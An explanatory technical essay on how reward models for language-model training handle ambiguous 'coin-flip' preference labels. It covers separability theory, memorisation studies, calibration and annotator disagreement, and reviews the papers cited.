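*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) derives the formula for C(n, d), the number of labellings of n pairs that some d-dimensional weight vector fits, by adding one pair at a time. If a vector that fits a labelling of the first n pairs gives the new pair a difference of exactly zero, it can be shifted slightly to fit either label on the new pair, so the old labelling yields two new ones. If no fitting vector does this, the old labelling yields only one. Requiring a zero difference on the new pair leaves d−1 dimensions, so C(n, d−1) of the old labellings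 yield two. This gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying it repeatedly gives the sum.

Dividing by 2^n gives the probability that random labels are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in n − 1 fair coin flips. At n = 2d, this means fewer than half heads in an odd number of flips, so the probability is exactly one half. For d = 4,096, a common hidden-state size, this happens at 8,192 pairs. The probability falls sharply around that point, from about 98 percent with 8,000 pairs to about 1 percent with 8,400.

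Below this threshold, the training labels do little to determine the ranking of a new pair. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some weight vectors that fit all the training labels put it on one side and others put it on the other. When d is large and n is below 2d, nearly every new point is ambiguous. Which response gets the higher reward then depends on which of the perfectly fitting weight vectors the training algorithm finds.

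Informative labels are easier to fit than random ones. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends Cover's threshold to labels that follow a logistic model. For pure coin flips, the best fit is infinite when d/n exceeds 1/2. As the labels become more predictable from the features, this threshold falls towards zero, so data with many more than two pairs per dimension can still be separable. If a linear rule determines every label, the data is separable no matter how many pairs there are.

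Adding coin-flip pairs to a clean dataset can make the reward gaps smaller, because the best fit to the clean data is infinite, and enough random labels make the data inseparable and the best fit finite. This happens whenever the number of pairs is large compared with the model's capacity to fit them, contrary to the usual claim that random labels widen the gaps.

### Inflation when the best fit is finite

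Even with enough pairs to rule out a perfect fit, the fitted rewards still pick up some chance patterns in the labels. The size of this error follows from a standard calculation. Near Δ = 0, one label carries statistical information of σ(0)·(1 − σ(0)) = 1/4 about Δ, so the estimate from k labels on a single pair has a variance of about 4/k. A linear layer has to estimate d weights from n labels. The weights have a covariance of about (4/n)·Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the feature differences. Averaged over new pairs, the variance of the fitted difference is

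(4/n)·trace(Σ⁻¹Σ) = 4d/n.

With ten pairs per dimension, the variance is therefore 0.4 and the typical gap is √0.4 ≈ 0.63. At that gap, the model predicts that 65 percent of annotators will prefer the higher-scored response, but the true figure is 50 percent. Collecting ten labels on each pair and fitting each pair separately would give the same error. With 100 pairs per dimension, or about 410,000 pairs for d = 4,096, the typical gap is 0.2 and the prediction is 55 percent.

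The mean margin would reflect only part of this. Fitting shifts the weights slightly toward each training label, which raises the mean margin on the training pairs by about 2d/n, or 0.2 with ten pairs per dimension. The mean margin on unseen coin-flip pairs stays at zero.

The formula 4d/n is a first-order approximation that underestimates the variance of the reward gap when there are few pairs per dimension. In *The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur, Chen and Candès (2017) analyse pure coin-flip labels and derive two equations that determine the size of the fitted weights when n and d are both large. Solving them numerically for ten pairs per dimension gives a variance of about 0.55, compared with 0.40 from the formula. The typical gap is then 0.74, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 68 percent. The correction grows as the number of pairs per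 dimension falls toward two, where the gap becomes infinite.

All these figures assume that the features are fixed, the pairs are independent, and developers fully minimise the loss with no penalty on large weights. The results of Candès and Sur and of Sur and colleagues also assume Gaussian feature differences. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) extends the separability threshold to elliptical distributions, a wider family that includes some with heavier tails. The independence assumption is less realistic for preference data, since pairs from one labeler's ranking share responses.

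The calculation also counts every feature dimension equally, even those along which the training pairs barely vary. Gradient descent fits labels slowly along those directions, as in the example with a = 0.1, so a short training run can behave as if d were smaller than the hidden state's size.

### Overconfidence with a correct model and ample data

Most datasets contain informative pairs as well as coin flips. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) show in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression is overconfident on such data too, even when the labels follow a logistic model and the number of examples n is much larger than the number of parameters d. Among examples to which the fitted model assigns a probability p above 0.5, the true frequency is lower than p by an amount of order d/n. They prove this for Gaussian features without regularisation, as n and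 d grow together with d/n fixed at a small value.

Their result also covers the direction of the error, which is systematically toward overconfidence when d grows along with n. In classical statistics, where d stays fixed as n grows, the error at a given predicted probability is about equally likely to be positive or negative. One reason for the overconfidence is that fitting noise raises some predictions and lowers others, so the examples with high predictions include a disproportionate number that the noise has raised.

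Simulations with 100 features agreed closely with the theory. The model was overconfident at every ratio from d/n = 0.01 to 0.25, and more so at higher ratios. The researchers then tried 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 features each. To get labels that truly followed a logistic model, they fitted one to the real labels and drew new random labels from its predicted probabilities. Logistic regression was overconfident on both sets of labels, and more so on the random ones.

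Bai, Mei and colleagues prove that the logistic function, which the Bradley-Terry model uses, produces overconfidence at every level. But a different curve they constructed to replace it produced slight underconfidence for predictions between 0.50 and 0.51, so overconfidence isn't inevitable for every model of this kind.

The d/n figure understates the problem on coin-flip pairs because it averages over all pairs with the same prediction, and many pairs with high predictions have lopsided true preferences. On a coin-flip pair, the entire fitted difference is an error. Bai, Mei and colleagues derive a formula that gives this error a variance of about 4d/n if all the labels are coin flips, and about 4.8d/n if the true reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. The typical fitted difference on a coin-flip pair shrinks only with the square root of d/n. With 100 pairs per dimension, d/n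 is 0.01, but that difference is still about 0.2.

### Training the whole network

Developers usually train the whole network rather than just its final layer. This changes the hidden states, so the limit of two random labels per feature dimension no longer applies. A model with 2 billion parameters and 80,000 training pairs has 25,000 parameters per pair. It can probably fit almost any set of labels if it can tell the pairs apart and training lasts long enough.

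No comparable formula gives the size of the resulting gaps. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) cautions that the classical theory doesn't directly apply to reward models, in which a single network scores every prompt and response. Parameter counts also don't reliably predict whether a network will learn rules shared by many pairs or fit each pair separately.

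The theory of margin growth covers only some networks. Soudry and colleagues' theorem applies to a network's last layer once the features stop changing and the data is separable. *Position* (2026) describes an extension by Lyu and Li to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In their experiments with small image classifiers, margins kept growing relative to the size of the weights after the training error reached zero. The attention mechanism in transformers isn't homogeneous, so the extension doesn't cover most reward models. Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models, can converge in a different direction from plain gradient descent. Margins may well grow in these models too, but we can't predict from the theorems how fast they grow or which unseen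 pairs end up with large gaps.

In practice, developers stop training long before the gaps become infinite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that reward models tend to underfit the recorded labels because of regularisation, and that this makes RLHF more robust than DPO. Even a small penalty makes the best-fitting gap finite. For a single label on an isolated pair, adding 0.05Δ² to the loss lowers the gap from infinity to about 1.6. The model then still gives the labelled winner an 84 percent chance of being preferred, when the true chance is 50 percent.

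Stopping early has a similar effect. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, study noisy labels in models with at least as many dimensions as examples. They prove that with a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the number of examples grows. If training continues to convergence, the expected loss on new data is unbounded and the predictions remain miscalibrated. The stopping time in their proof depends on the true parameters, which developers don't know, so the theorem doesn't show how to find it in practice.

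The table lists the main conditions, with k for the number of labels on one pair.

| Condition | Effect on reward gaps |
|---|---|
| Many random labels on the same pair | The gap shrinks towards zero, and is typically about 2/√k |
| One label per pair, with a loop among three responses | The three rewards move together |
| One label per pair, with separable data and long training | All training gaps grow without limit, roughly as log t |
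| A linear layer on fixed features, with random labels on many more than two pairs per dimension | Gaps stay finite, at about 2√(d/n) on unseen pairs |
| Clean separable data, plus enough coin-flip pairs to make it inseparable | The best-fitting gaps fall from infinite to finite |
| Similar pairs with opposite labels, which the model tells apart by an incidental feature | Gaps grow most on unseen pairs that differ strongly in that feature |
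| A fully trained network that fits labels pair by pair | Gaps grow with repeated passes, at a rate no current formula predicts |
| A penalty on large weights, or early stopping | Gaps stay finite even on separable data |

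## Do real reward models memorise ambiguous pairs, and whose margins grow?

Reward models memorise many of their training labels when trained for several passes over the data. The margins that grow most tend to be on pairs where annotators had strong preferences, and the margin on an ambiguous pair can still be close to zero after a single pass. However, margins can become large when a model trains repeatedly on only ambiguous pairs.

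Papers on noisy preference data often assume that reward models memorise the noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), for example, describes reward models as tending to memorise erroneous patterns in such data. To check this for coin-flip pairs, researchers have to identify the ambiguous pairs, then measure their margins separately from those of other pairs.

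### Ten reward models trained on the same labels

In an early study from 2024, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 comparisons. Each model started from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and saw the same labels in a different order. For each pair, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins, and used the mean to measure preference strength.

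The mean margin was below zero for about 25 percent of the training pairs. The models had trained on those pairs and still ranked the responses the other way round, so they hadn't memorised the labels. The paper gives one epoch as its standard setting, so the models had probably seen each label only once.

To check the measure, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs again. It agreed with the original label on 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the highest mean margins and on 16.4 percent of the 500 with the lowest. For the 500 pairs with mean margins near zero, it agreed on 54.4 percent, about two standard errors above one half. A group of clear pairs with half their labels wrong would give the same result, so this figure alone doesn't prove that the pairs were coin flips.

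The ten models' margins on the ambiguous pair about a running routine had a mean of 0.0027 and a standard deviation of only 0.22, so the near-zero mean was not the result of large margins in opposite directions cancelling out. A typical model predicted a split of about 55 to 45. The standard deviation happens to match the jitter calculated earlier for an effective step size of 0.1, although nobody has measured the step size for this pair. Across the dataset, the standard deviation was low for pairs with mean margins in the middle of the range and rose towards both ends, so small margins were typical of pairs with a mean near zero.

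These results don't rule out that reward models memorise some coin-flip pairs, because selecting pairs with a mean margin near zero excludes memorised ones. All ten models trained on the same recorded label for each pair, so if they had memorised it, all ten margins would have been positive and the pair would have looked like a clear preference. But the running example does show that models can train on a pair alongside many clear ones and still give its two responses almost equal rewards.

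### Training on ambiguous pairs alone

Wang and colleagues also sorted the training pairs by mean margin, divided them into ten equal bands and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the lowest two bands did worse than random guessing on the validation set. Swapping the labels in those bands improved the models, so many of the labels were probably wrong rather than random. Models trained on the bands from 20 to 40 percent, where the mean margins were around zero, reached an accuracy of about 0.5. Models trained on higher bands were much better, although the top band didn't produce the best one.

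An accuracy of 0.5 doesn't show how large the reward gaps are. Each band held about 15,300 pairs, so over the 2,000 training steps plotted, at 32 pairs per step, each model went through its band about four times. Each pair had one label, and the models had far more parameters than there were pairs. Under these conditions, random labels should widen the gap between the two rewards in a pair.

A further experiment on the 30–40 percent band suggests that this happened. The scale of its validation-loss plot runs from 1.0 to 3.5, whereas a model that gave every response the same reward would have a loss of 0.69. If a model had the same gap d on every unseen pair and ranked a share a of them as labelled, its average loss would be

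log(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − a)·d.

With a = 0.55, a loss of 1.0 requires a gap of 1.9, and a loss of 3.5 requires a gap of 7.8. The plot compares three training methods, and the one that used soft labels presumably stayed near the bottom of the scale. But even at a gap of 1.9, the model gives the response it scores higher a 0.87 probability of being preferred, on pairs that it ranks little better than chance.

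Clear labels seem to have produced similar growth. For the top band, the loss scale runs up to 3.0 and the accuracies lie between about 0.61 and 0.68. At an accuracy of 0.65, a loss of 3.0 requires a gap of 8.6. The researchers also report that the training loss fell faster on this band than on the others, while the validation loss rose. Several passes over a small set of pairs can therefore inflate the gaps whether or not the labels are random. Unlike a model trained on random labels, one trained on clear labels also learns to rank unseen pairs better than chance.

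### After the first pass

When OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT (2022), it first shuffled the pairs from all prompts into one dataset, and the model overfitted within a single pass. In a labeler's ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same response up to eight times. Processing all of a prompt's comparisons together solved this and improved accuracy and loss on validation data, but training for several epochs still led to overfitting. OpenAI attributed the problem to correlation between comparisons from the same ranking rather than to random labels, and it didn't report results separately for close and clear pairs. The finding mainly shows that a large reward model can overfit after little repetition.

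Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern across epochs. During the first epoch, accuracy on training and validation pairs rose almost together. After that, training accuracy kept rising while validation accuracy stalled or fell. With the standard loss, validation accuracy peaked at about 4,500 steps, near the end of the first epoch, which takes roughly 4,800 steps.

The rewards kept growing, with plotted scores running from roughly −5 to 10 after 1,000 steps and from roughly −50 to 50 after 10,000, or about two epochs. The researchers call this reward inflation and note that the difference between chosen and rejected responses hardly changed. Individual gaps could still have grown, because gaps that widen in both directions can leave the mean margin unchanged. The wider range of rewards doesn't prove that they did, since the model might have given all responses to some prompts higher rewards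 than all responses to others.

The predicted probabilities are better evidence, because they depend only on the reward difference within each pair. By the end of training, the vast majority were close to 0 or 1 on both training and validation pairs. The 20–40 percent band makes up a fifth of the data, so some ambiguous pairs probably had large reward differences by then too.

Swapping the labels on the lowest 10 percent of pairs made the probabilities reach these extremes in about 5,000 steps instead of 10,000. The original labels on those pairs had apparently kept the gaps smaller by contradicting what the model learned from the other pairs. Wang and colleagues considered most of those labels wrong rather than random. Coin-flip labels should have a weaker effect, because only about half of them would contradict any given rule.

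Cohere's researchers report a more dramatic failure in *Command A* (2025), where performance collapsed on a second epoch, which they attribute to memorisation.

### Measuring memorisation pair by pair

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) test for memorisation by comparing models that trained on a pair with models that didn't. High training accuracy can't prove that a model has memorised a pair, because the model might have ranked it correctly without training on it.

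They trained 25 reward models on each of two datasets. PRISM contains 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated each response from 1 to 100. The English-language part of Community Alignment contains 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States, who picked the best of four responses. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models, and the other five never saw it. The researchers define counterfactual memorisation as

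(mean probability of the recorded choice among the 20 models) − (the same mean among the other five).

If the 20 models trained on a pair give the chosen response an average probability of 0.9 and the five not trained on it give 0.3, the memorisation score is 0.6. The researchers assigned whole users to the training or held-out set, so those five models hadn't seen the same user's other choices either. They acknowledge that an average over five models is a noisy estimate.

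The researchers trained their reward models from Llama 3.2 1B for three epochs with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. One epoch gave the best validation results, but they trained for longer to study memorisation. Between one and three epochs, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 65 to 63 percent on PRISM and from 72 to 69 percent on Community Alignment.

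The training loss dropped sharply at each epoch boundary, when the model began to see the same pairs again. This is a typical sign of memorisation, and it persisted in five runs that the researchers extended to ten epochs. Yet most pairs had low memorisation scores after three epochs, as models gave the recorded choice a high probability whether or not they had trained on the pair.

To find out which pairs had high scores, Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a regression model that predicts the two averages from features of the pair. In PRISM, the difference between the user's ratings of the two responses contributed, on average, about three times as much to the prediction for models that had trained on the pair as for models that hadn't. The trained models gave the recorded choice a higher probability when the rating difference was larger. For the other models, the rating difference mattered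 little except at the extremes. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers used disagreement between users on the same prompt instead, and found a similar pattern.

This is evidence against the simple explanation that random labels on ambiguous pairs account for most of the memorisation and growth in margins. Verhoeven and colleagues found that models memorised pairs with strong stated preferences more than those with weak ones. They call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and save memorisation for difficult or controversial ones. Memorisation makes sense for pairs like the two Go programs, where a small detail determines which response is better. But it doesn't help with a coin-flip pair, because the best prediction is 0.5 whether or not the model has seen the label.

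The gradient calculations offer one explanation for the pattern. Clear pairs tend to share features, such as whether a response answers the question, so training on one raises the margins of many others. Training on other pairs doesn't help the model fit a random label in this way, so it has to use incidental features. In the two-feature example, fitting the label took a hundred times as many steps when the incidental feature was ten times smaller.

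### Where coin-flip pairs end up

Verhoeven and colleagues plotted every pair by its two averages and used language models to describe typical features of different regions of the plot. In PRISM, the middle region, where both averages were moderate, included responses on controversial political topics. If people are evenly divided on such a pair, its averages should be near 0.5.

The evidence for this is weak. One feature associated with the middle region, described as "gives detailed factual background on conflict", correlated at only 0.22 with a language model's annotations of whether responses fit that description. The researchers call the overall finding tentative, and the regions were much harder to tell apart in Community Alignment. Conversations in which PRISM asked users to discuss a controversial subject also had slightly lower memorisation scores than unguided ones.

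Coin-flip pairs can lie away from the middle of the map. Suppose annotators are evenly split between a long answer and a short one, but models that haven't seen the pair give the long answer a probability of 0.8. The pair's position then depends on which answer the label happened to favour. The table gives made-up examples.

| Coin-flip pair | Probability of the recorded choice, models trained on the pair | Same probability, other models | Memorisation score |
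|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rewards, label not memorised | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Equal rewards, label memorised | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Models favour the long answer, annotator chose it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Models favour the long answer, annotator chose the short one | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The last two rows could describe the same pair with different labels. The pair would look easy with one label and like a heavily memorised exception with the other. In PRISM, the region with the highest memorisation scores contained many pairs where the annotator had chosen a very short response, sometimes a single word. Models also had to memorise many cases where the annotator preferred a refusal, or a response from a generally less popular language model. Some of those choices were probably right for the prompt and others arbitrary, but one label per pair isn't enough to tell which are which.

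A large rating difference doesn't rule out a coin-flip pair either. Someone who rates two responses 95 and 20 is sure of their choice, but another user might be just as sure of the opposite, as with the long and short answers about necklaces. Such preferences would be hard to predict from other people's choices. That would help explain why the rating difference mattered so little for models that hadn't trained on the pair, although models of this size may also have missed qualities that most users would notice. So the person who rated each of the most memorised pairs had a strong preference, but some of these pairs may still have a preference probability near 0.5.

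### How the loss and repeated prompts affect these results

Part of the PRISM result comes from the training loss. Verhoeven and colleagues included a term m in the loss that depends on the rating difference, rising in four steps from 0 for the smallest differences to 1 for the largest. They took this from Meta's Llama 2, whose loss is −log σ(margin − m), so a strongly preferred response needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. Their formula has a plus sign before m, which would have the opposite effect and is probably a misprint.

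With Llama 2's loss, the growth equation for a pair that the model can fit independently of the others becomes

Δ + e^(Δ−m) = e^(−m) + t.

At t = 10, the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.95 if m = 1 and 0.90 if m = 0. So even if the labels were equally easy to fit, the pairs with the largest rating differences would appear somewhat more memorised.

Community Alignment has no ratings that could go into the loss. (One sentence in the paper's appendix, apparently a mistake, says that the loss included a rating term for this dataset.) Its result has another explanation. The dataset's creators gave users a ready-made opening prompt in about 2 percent of cases, so several people judged the same responses. Verhoeven and colleagues estimated preference strength from these repeats. If users disagree, the training data contains conflicting labels for identical inputs, and the model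 can't fit them all.

For example, suppose that 60 percent of users choose A and the model has learned to predict exactly that. The average probability it gives to the recorded choice is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

If everyone chooses A, training can push this figure towards 1, so disputed pairs would have looked less memorised than unanimous ones in any case. This is the averaging over many labels described earlier, and it doesn't show what happens to a disputed pair with only one label.

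These reward models were trained with LoRA. Earlier studies of language models generally found that LoRA leads to less memorisation than training all the weights, at the same level of performance, so fully trained reward models may begin to fit random labels sooner. In a smaller replication with a 3-billion-parameter model, memorisation was slightly higher, but the same kinds of pairs had high scores.

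### Where the growth happens inside the network

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, traced the growth in reward differences to the hidden states. The reward is the product of the length of the final layer's weight vector, the length of the hidden state, and the cosine of the angle between them. In four models from the Llama and Qwen families, the weight vector's length stayed within about 2 percent of its initial value of 1.

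The distance between the hidden states of the chosen and rejected responses kept growing, even within one epoch, and became more uneven, with a long tail of pairs that were very far apart. A developer who watched only the final layer's weights in these reward models would miss this growth, although in the image classifier described earlier those weights roughly doubled in size. Xie and colleagues found that greater distances also make the reward difference more sensitive to later updates.

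In the main experiments, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, labelled the 51,200 training pairs. It would have given each pair the same label if run again, so these experiments didn't test coin-flip labels. The Bradley-Terry loss can evidently spread the hidden states apart without them.

Hong and colleagues propose a sum-to-zero penalty. They average all the rewards in a batch, square the result and add a small multiple λ of it to the loss. In models trained with this penalty, hidden-state lengths varied less. These models also agreed better with ArmoRM on new prompts and on responses from language models that weren't in the training data. By contrast, a loss designed to widen the margins further did consistently worse than the ordinary loss.

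The sum-to-zero penalty has the same derivative for every reward in the batch, so it directly moves both rewards in a pair by the same amount. Any effect on the gap between them has to come through the parameters that all the responses share. The paper gives a derivative proportional to each response's own reward, but that is the derivative of a different penalty, on the sum of the squared rewards, which would directly discourage large gaps.

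The table shows the percentage accuracy on RM-Bench of 8-billion-parameter reward models trained on Skywork's preference data. RM-Bench includes pairs with subtle differences.

| Loss | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty, λ = 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| Sum-to-zero penalty, λ = 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

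The stronger penalty raised accuracy by 7.9 points on hard pairs and lowered it by 6.5 on easy ones, leaving the overall score almost unchanged. Hong and colleagues consider this a good tradeoff because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a language model performs after training on the rewards. But the hard pairs in RM-Bench have a correct answer, so better accuracy on them doesn't show that the model gives smaller reward gaps to pairs without a correct answer.

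### Experiments with random labels

Wu randomly swapped half the labels in Anthropic's data, which turns every label into a coin flip. Swapping a tenth of the labels reversed a model's preference 11 percent of the time, and swapping half reversed it 44 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from unrelated rankings. This rate describes only the order of the rewards, and the mean margin can't show how large the gaps between them became either.

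*Beyond Binary Preferences* reports on longer training, five epochs on data in which some or all labels were arbitrary. When a quarter of the labels were arbitrary, accuracy on RewardBench was 0.804, which the researchers call competitive with training on clean labels. Accuracy held up best on safety pairs and fell more on reasoning and difficult chat pairs. These models used a loss for graded preferences rather than the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, and accuracy can't show whether their margins grew.

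Both experiments also spread the random labels evenly over the data, so many of them fell on clear pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that real disagreement is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. This matters for memorisation because a random label on a clear pair has an even chance of contradicting a rule that many other labels support, while a coin-flip pair may have no rule to contradict.

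None of these studies tracked the gaps on known coin-flip pairs during otherwise normal training. To do so, researchers could collect pairs on which many annotators split evenly, give each a single random label, mix some of them into an informative dataset, and hold out the rest. They would record the gaps on both sets after every epoch. A second run with every random label reversed would help distinguish memorised labels from general rules. If r_A − r_B is 2 after a label for A and −2 after a label for B, the label caused the gap. If it is 2 in both runs, the model scores A higher for some other reason, such as its length.

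## What do coin-flip labels do to calibration?

A reward model is overconfident on a coin-flip pair whenever it gives the two responses clearly different rewards, whether the difference comes from a memorised label or from a general rule such as "longer is better". Random training labels don't always cause this overconfidence. When they do, it can go undetected in a test that averages over all pairs, because underconfidence on clear pairs can cancel it out.

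### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To test calibration, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins, such as all the pairs where it gives response A a probability between 0.7 and 0.8. For each bin, they compare the average prediction with how often annotators chose A. A reliability diagram plots the observed frequency against the prediction, so a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

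ECE = sum over bins of (share of pairs in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If a researcher plots the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, the observed frequency is then 100 percent in every bin, whether or not the model is calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, therefore counts each pair twice, once in each order, with opposite labels. An overconfident model then produces a curve flatter than the diagonal. Plotting accuracy against the size of the reward gap and comparing it with σ(gap) gives the same information.

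The earlier model with a gap of 3 on 1,000 coin-flip pairs has an ECE of 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45. Much smaller values are hard to interpret on small test sets, because with 50 pairs in a bin and predictions near 0.5, chance alone moves the observed frequency by about 6 percentage points on average.

### What confidence costs on a coin flip

Accuracy on unseen coin-flip pairs is one half, so the earlier formula for the average loss at a gap of d becomes

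log(1 + e^(−d)) + d/2.

| Gap | Predicted probability of the higher-scored response | Calibration error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 2.02 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.50 | 4.00 |

A small gap d adds only about d²/8 to the loss, so the typical gap of 0.22 in the earlier jitter estimate adds 0.006. For large gaps, each additional unit adds about half a unit of loss, while the ECE levels off at 0.5. The loss on unseen pairs is therefore better than the ECE for detecting very large gaps.

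### How often annotators disagree, and why

These calculations assume that p is known, but a dataset with one label per pair doesn't contain p. Zhang and colleagues used two datasets with several judgments per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each compared by four annotators, who could declare a tie or call their preference slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness.

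The researchers called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. Diverging pairs make up 39 percent of MultiPref and 24 percent of HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's public release had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers restored them.

The table gives the full breakdown of causes in their samples. A disagreement can have several causes, so the percentages don't add up to 100.

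| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals over the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
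| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One ambiguous prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response, the model describes itself as a robust and scalable database server. In the other, it displays a command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable interpretations of the prompt, and annotators might still disagree about which is better even if they were more careful.

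A diverging pair isn't always a coin flip, though. If 90 percent of people prefer A, four annotators will still disagree about a third of the time. Conversely, all four will agree on one coin-flip pair in eight. The correct prediction for a MultiPref pair that splits three to one may well be 0.75. A narrower group, in which each response was significantly better according to at least one annotator, makes up 11 percent of MultiPref and 15 percent of HelpSteer2. It probably contains a higher share of true coin flips.

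### What reward models predict on these pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label separately. They tested the models on 500 unseen pairs from each dataset. The table gives the average probability the models assigned to the response they scored higher.

| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
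|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preferences | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Agreed ties | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

An agreed tie is a pair that most annotators called equal, so the right prediction is close to 0.5. All four models were overconfident on these pairs, but less so when trained on all labels. Skywork's much larger public reward model, with 27 billion parameters, had an average prediction of 0.76 on MultiPref's agreed ties and 0.84 on its agreed preferences.

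The models did worse on diverging pairs, where annotators had strong preferences on both sides, than on ties. The reward gaps on diverging pairs resembled those on agreed preferences. The researchers tested whether a small gap could identify diverging pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen agreed one, so guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored 0.458 and 0.438 on MultiPref and 0.482 and 0.489 on HelpSteer2, which means a diverging pair was slightly more likely to have the larger gap.

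The researchers also trained regression models to predict the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. With averaged scores as targets, these models separated the two responses by 1.57 points on agreed preferences and 0.86 on agreed ties. The difference was 1.22 points on all diverging pairs, about midway between those figures, and 1.34 on the strongly disputed ones. "Resembled" is therefore a little too strong for the regression models, although they separated the responses more in the strongest disputes than in milder ones.

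Language models used to compare responses in place of people, known as AI judges, are similarly decisive. With one widely used prompt, a judge picked a winner on 73.8 percent of MultiPref's pairs with diverging preferences and 73.1 percent of those with agreed preferences. When one response complied with a questionable request and the other refused, the judge preferred compliance 68 percent of the time and refusal 18 percent. If developers use such a judge to label training data, pairs that would be coin flips among people can get consistent labels, and a reward model can learn the judge's preferences as if everyone shared them.

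### Majority voting and the loss

Majority voting makes annotators look more unanimous than they are. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer A in each of many similar pairs. A then wins 60 percent of individual labels but 68 percent of five-label majority votes. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on the majority votes fits the reward model to 68 percent instead of 60.

| Share of annotators who prefer A | Best-fitting gap, individual labels | Best-fitting gap, majority of five |
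|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.75 |

Taking the majority vote of five labels roughly doubles every reward gap except the one at 50 percent, because the majority of five fair coin flips is also a fair coin flip. Voting can still affect coin-flip pairs indirectly, since all pairs share the model's parameters. If voting on uneven pairs makes the model reward length twice as strongly, the gap between a long and a short answer also grows on pairs where the labels are evenly split.

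The MultiPref results fit this explanation. Training on all labels reduced the reward gap, calculated from the average probabilities, from about 1.3 to 0.7 on agreed preferences and from about 0.7 to 0.3 on agreed ties. Both gaps roughly halved, as they would if all the model's rewards were multiplied by one half. On HelpSteer2 the reductions were smaller, about 14 percent and 25 percent respectively. The comparison is imperfect because training on all labels also uses each pair several times.

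However, using all labels didn't make the models better at detecting disputes. The AUROC fell slightly on MultiPref and barely changed on HelpSteer2. The Bradley-Terry loss can't be the whole explanation, since the regression models use a different loss and did just as badly, with AUROCs of 0.488 for averaged scores and 0.481 for individual ones.

All these models give each response a single reward, which can't show how much people's judgments of it vary. If annotators prefer longer answers on average, a model that has learned this preference will give a long answer a higher reward than a short one, even when annotators are evenly split between the two.

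### Rewards with a spread

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response's reward, where s represents disagreement among annotators. The difference between two rewards then follows a normal distribution with mean μ_A − μ_B and variance

s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ·s_A·s_B.

The correlation ρ represents an annotator's tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, the researchers set ρ to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie, multiplied by a constant between 0 and 1. They divided the possible differences into label ranges: a tie between −0.5 and 0.5, a slight preference up to 1.5, and a significant preference beyond that. Training adjusts the predicted share in each range to match the annotators' labels.

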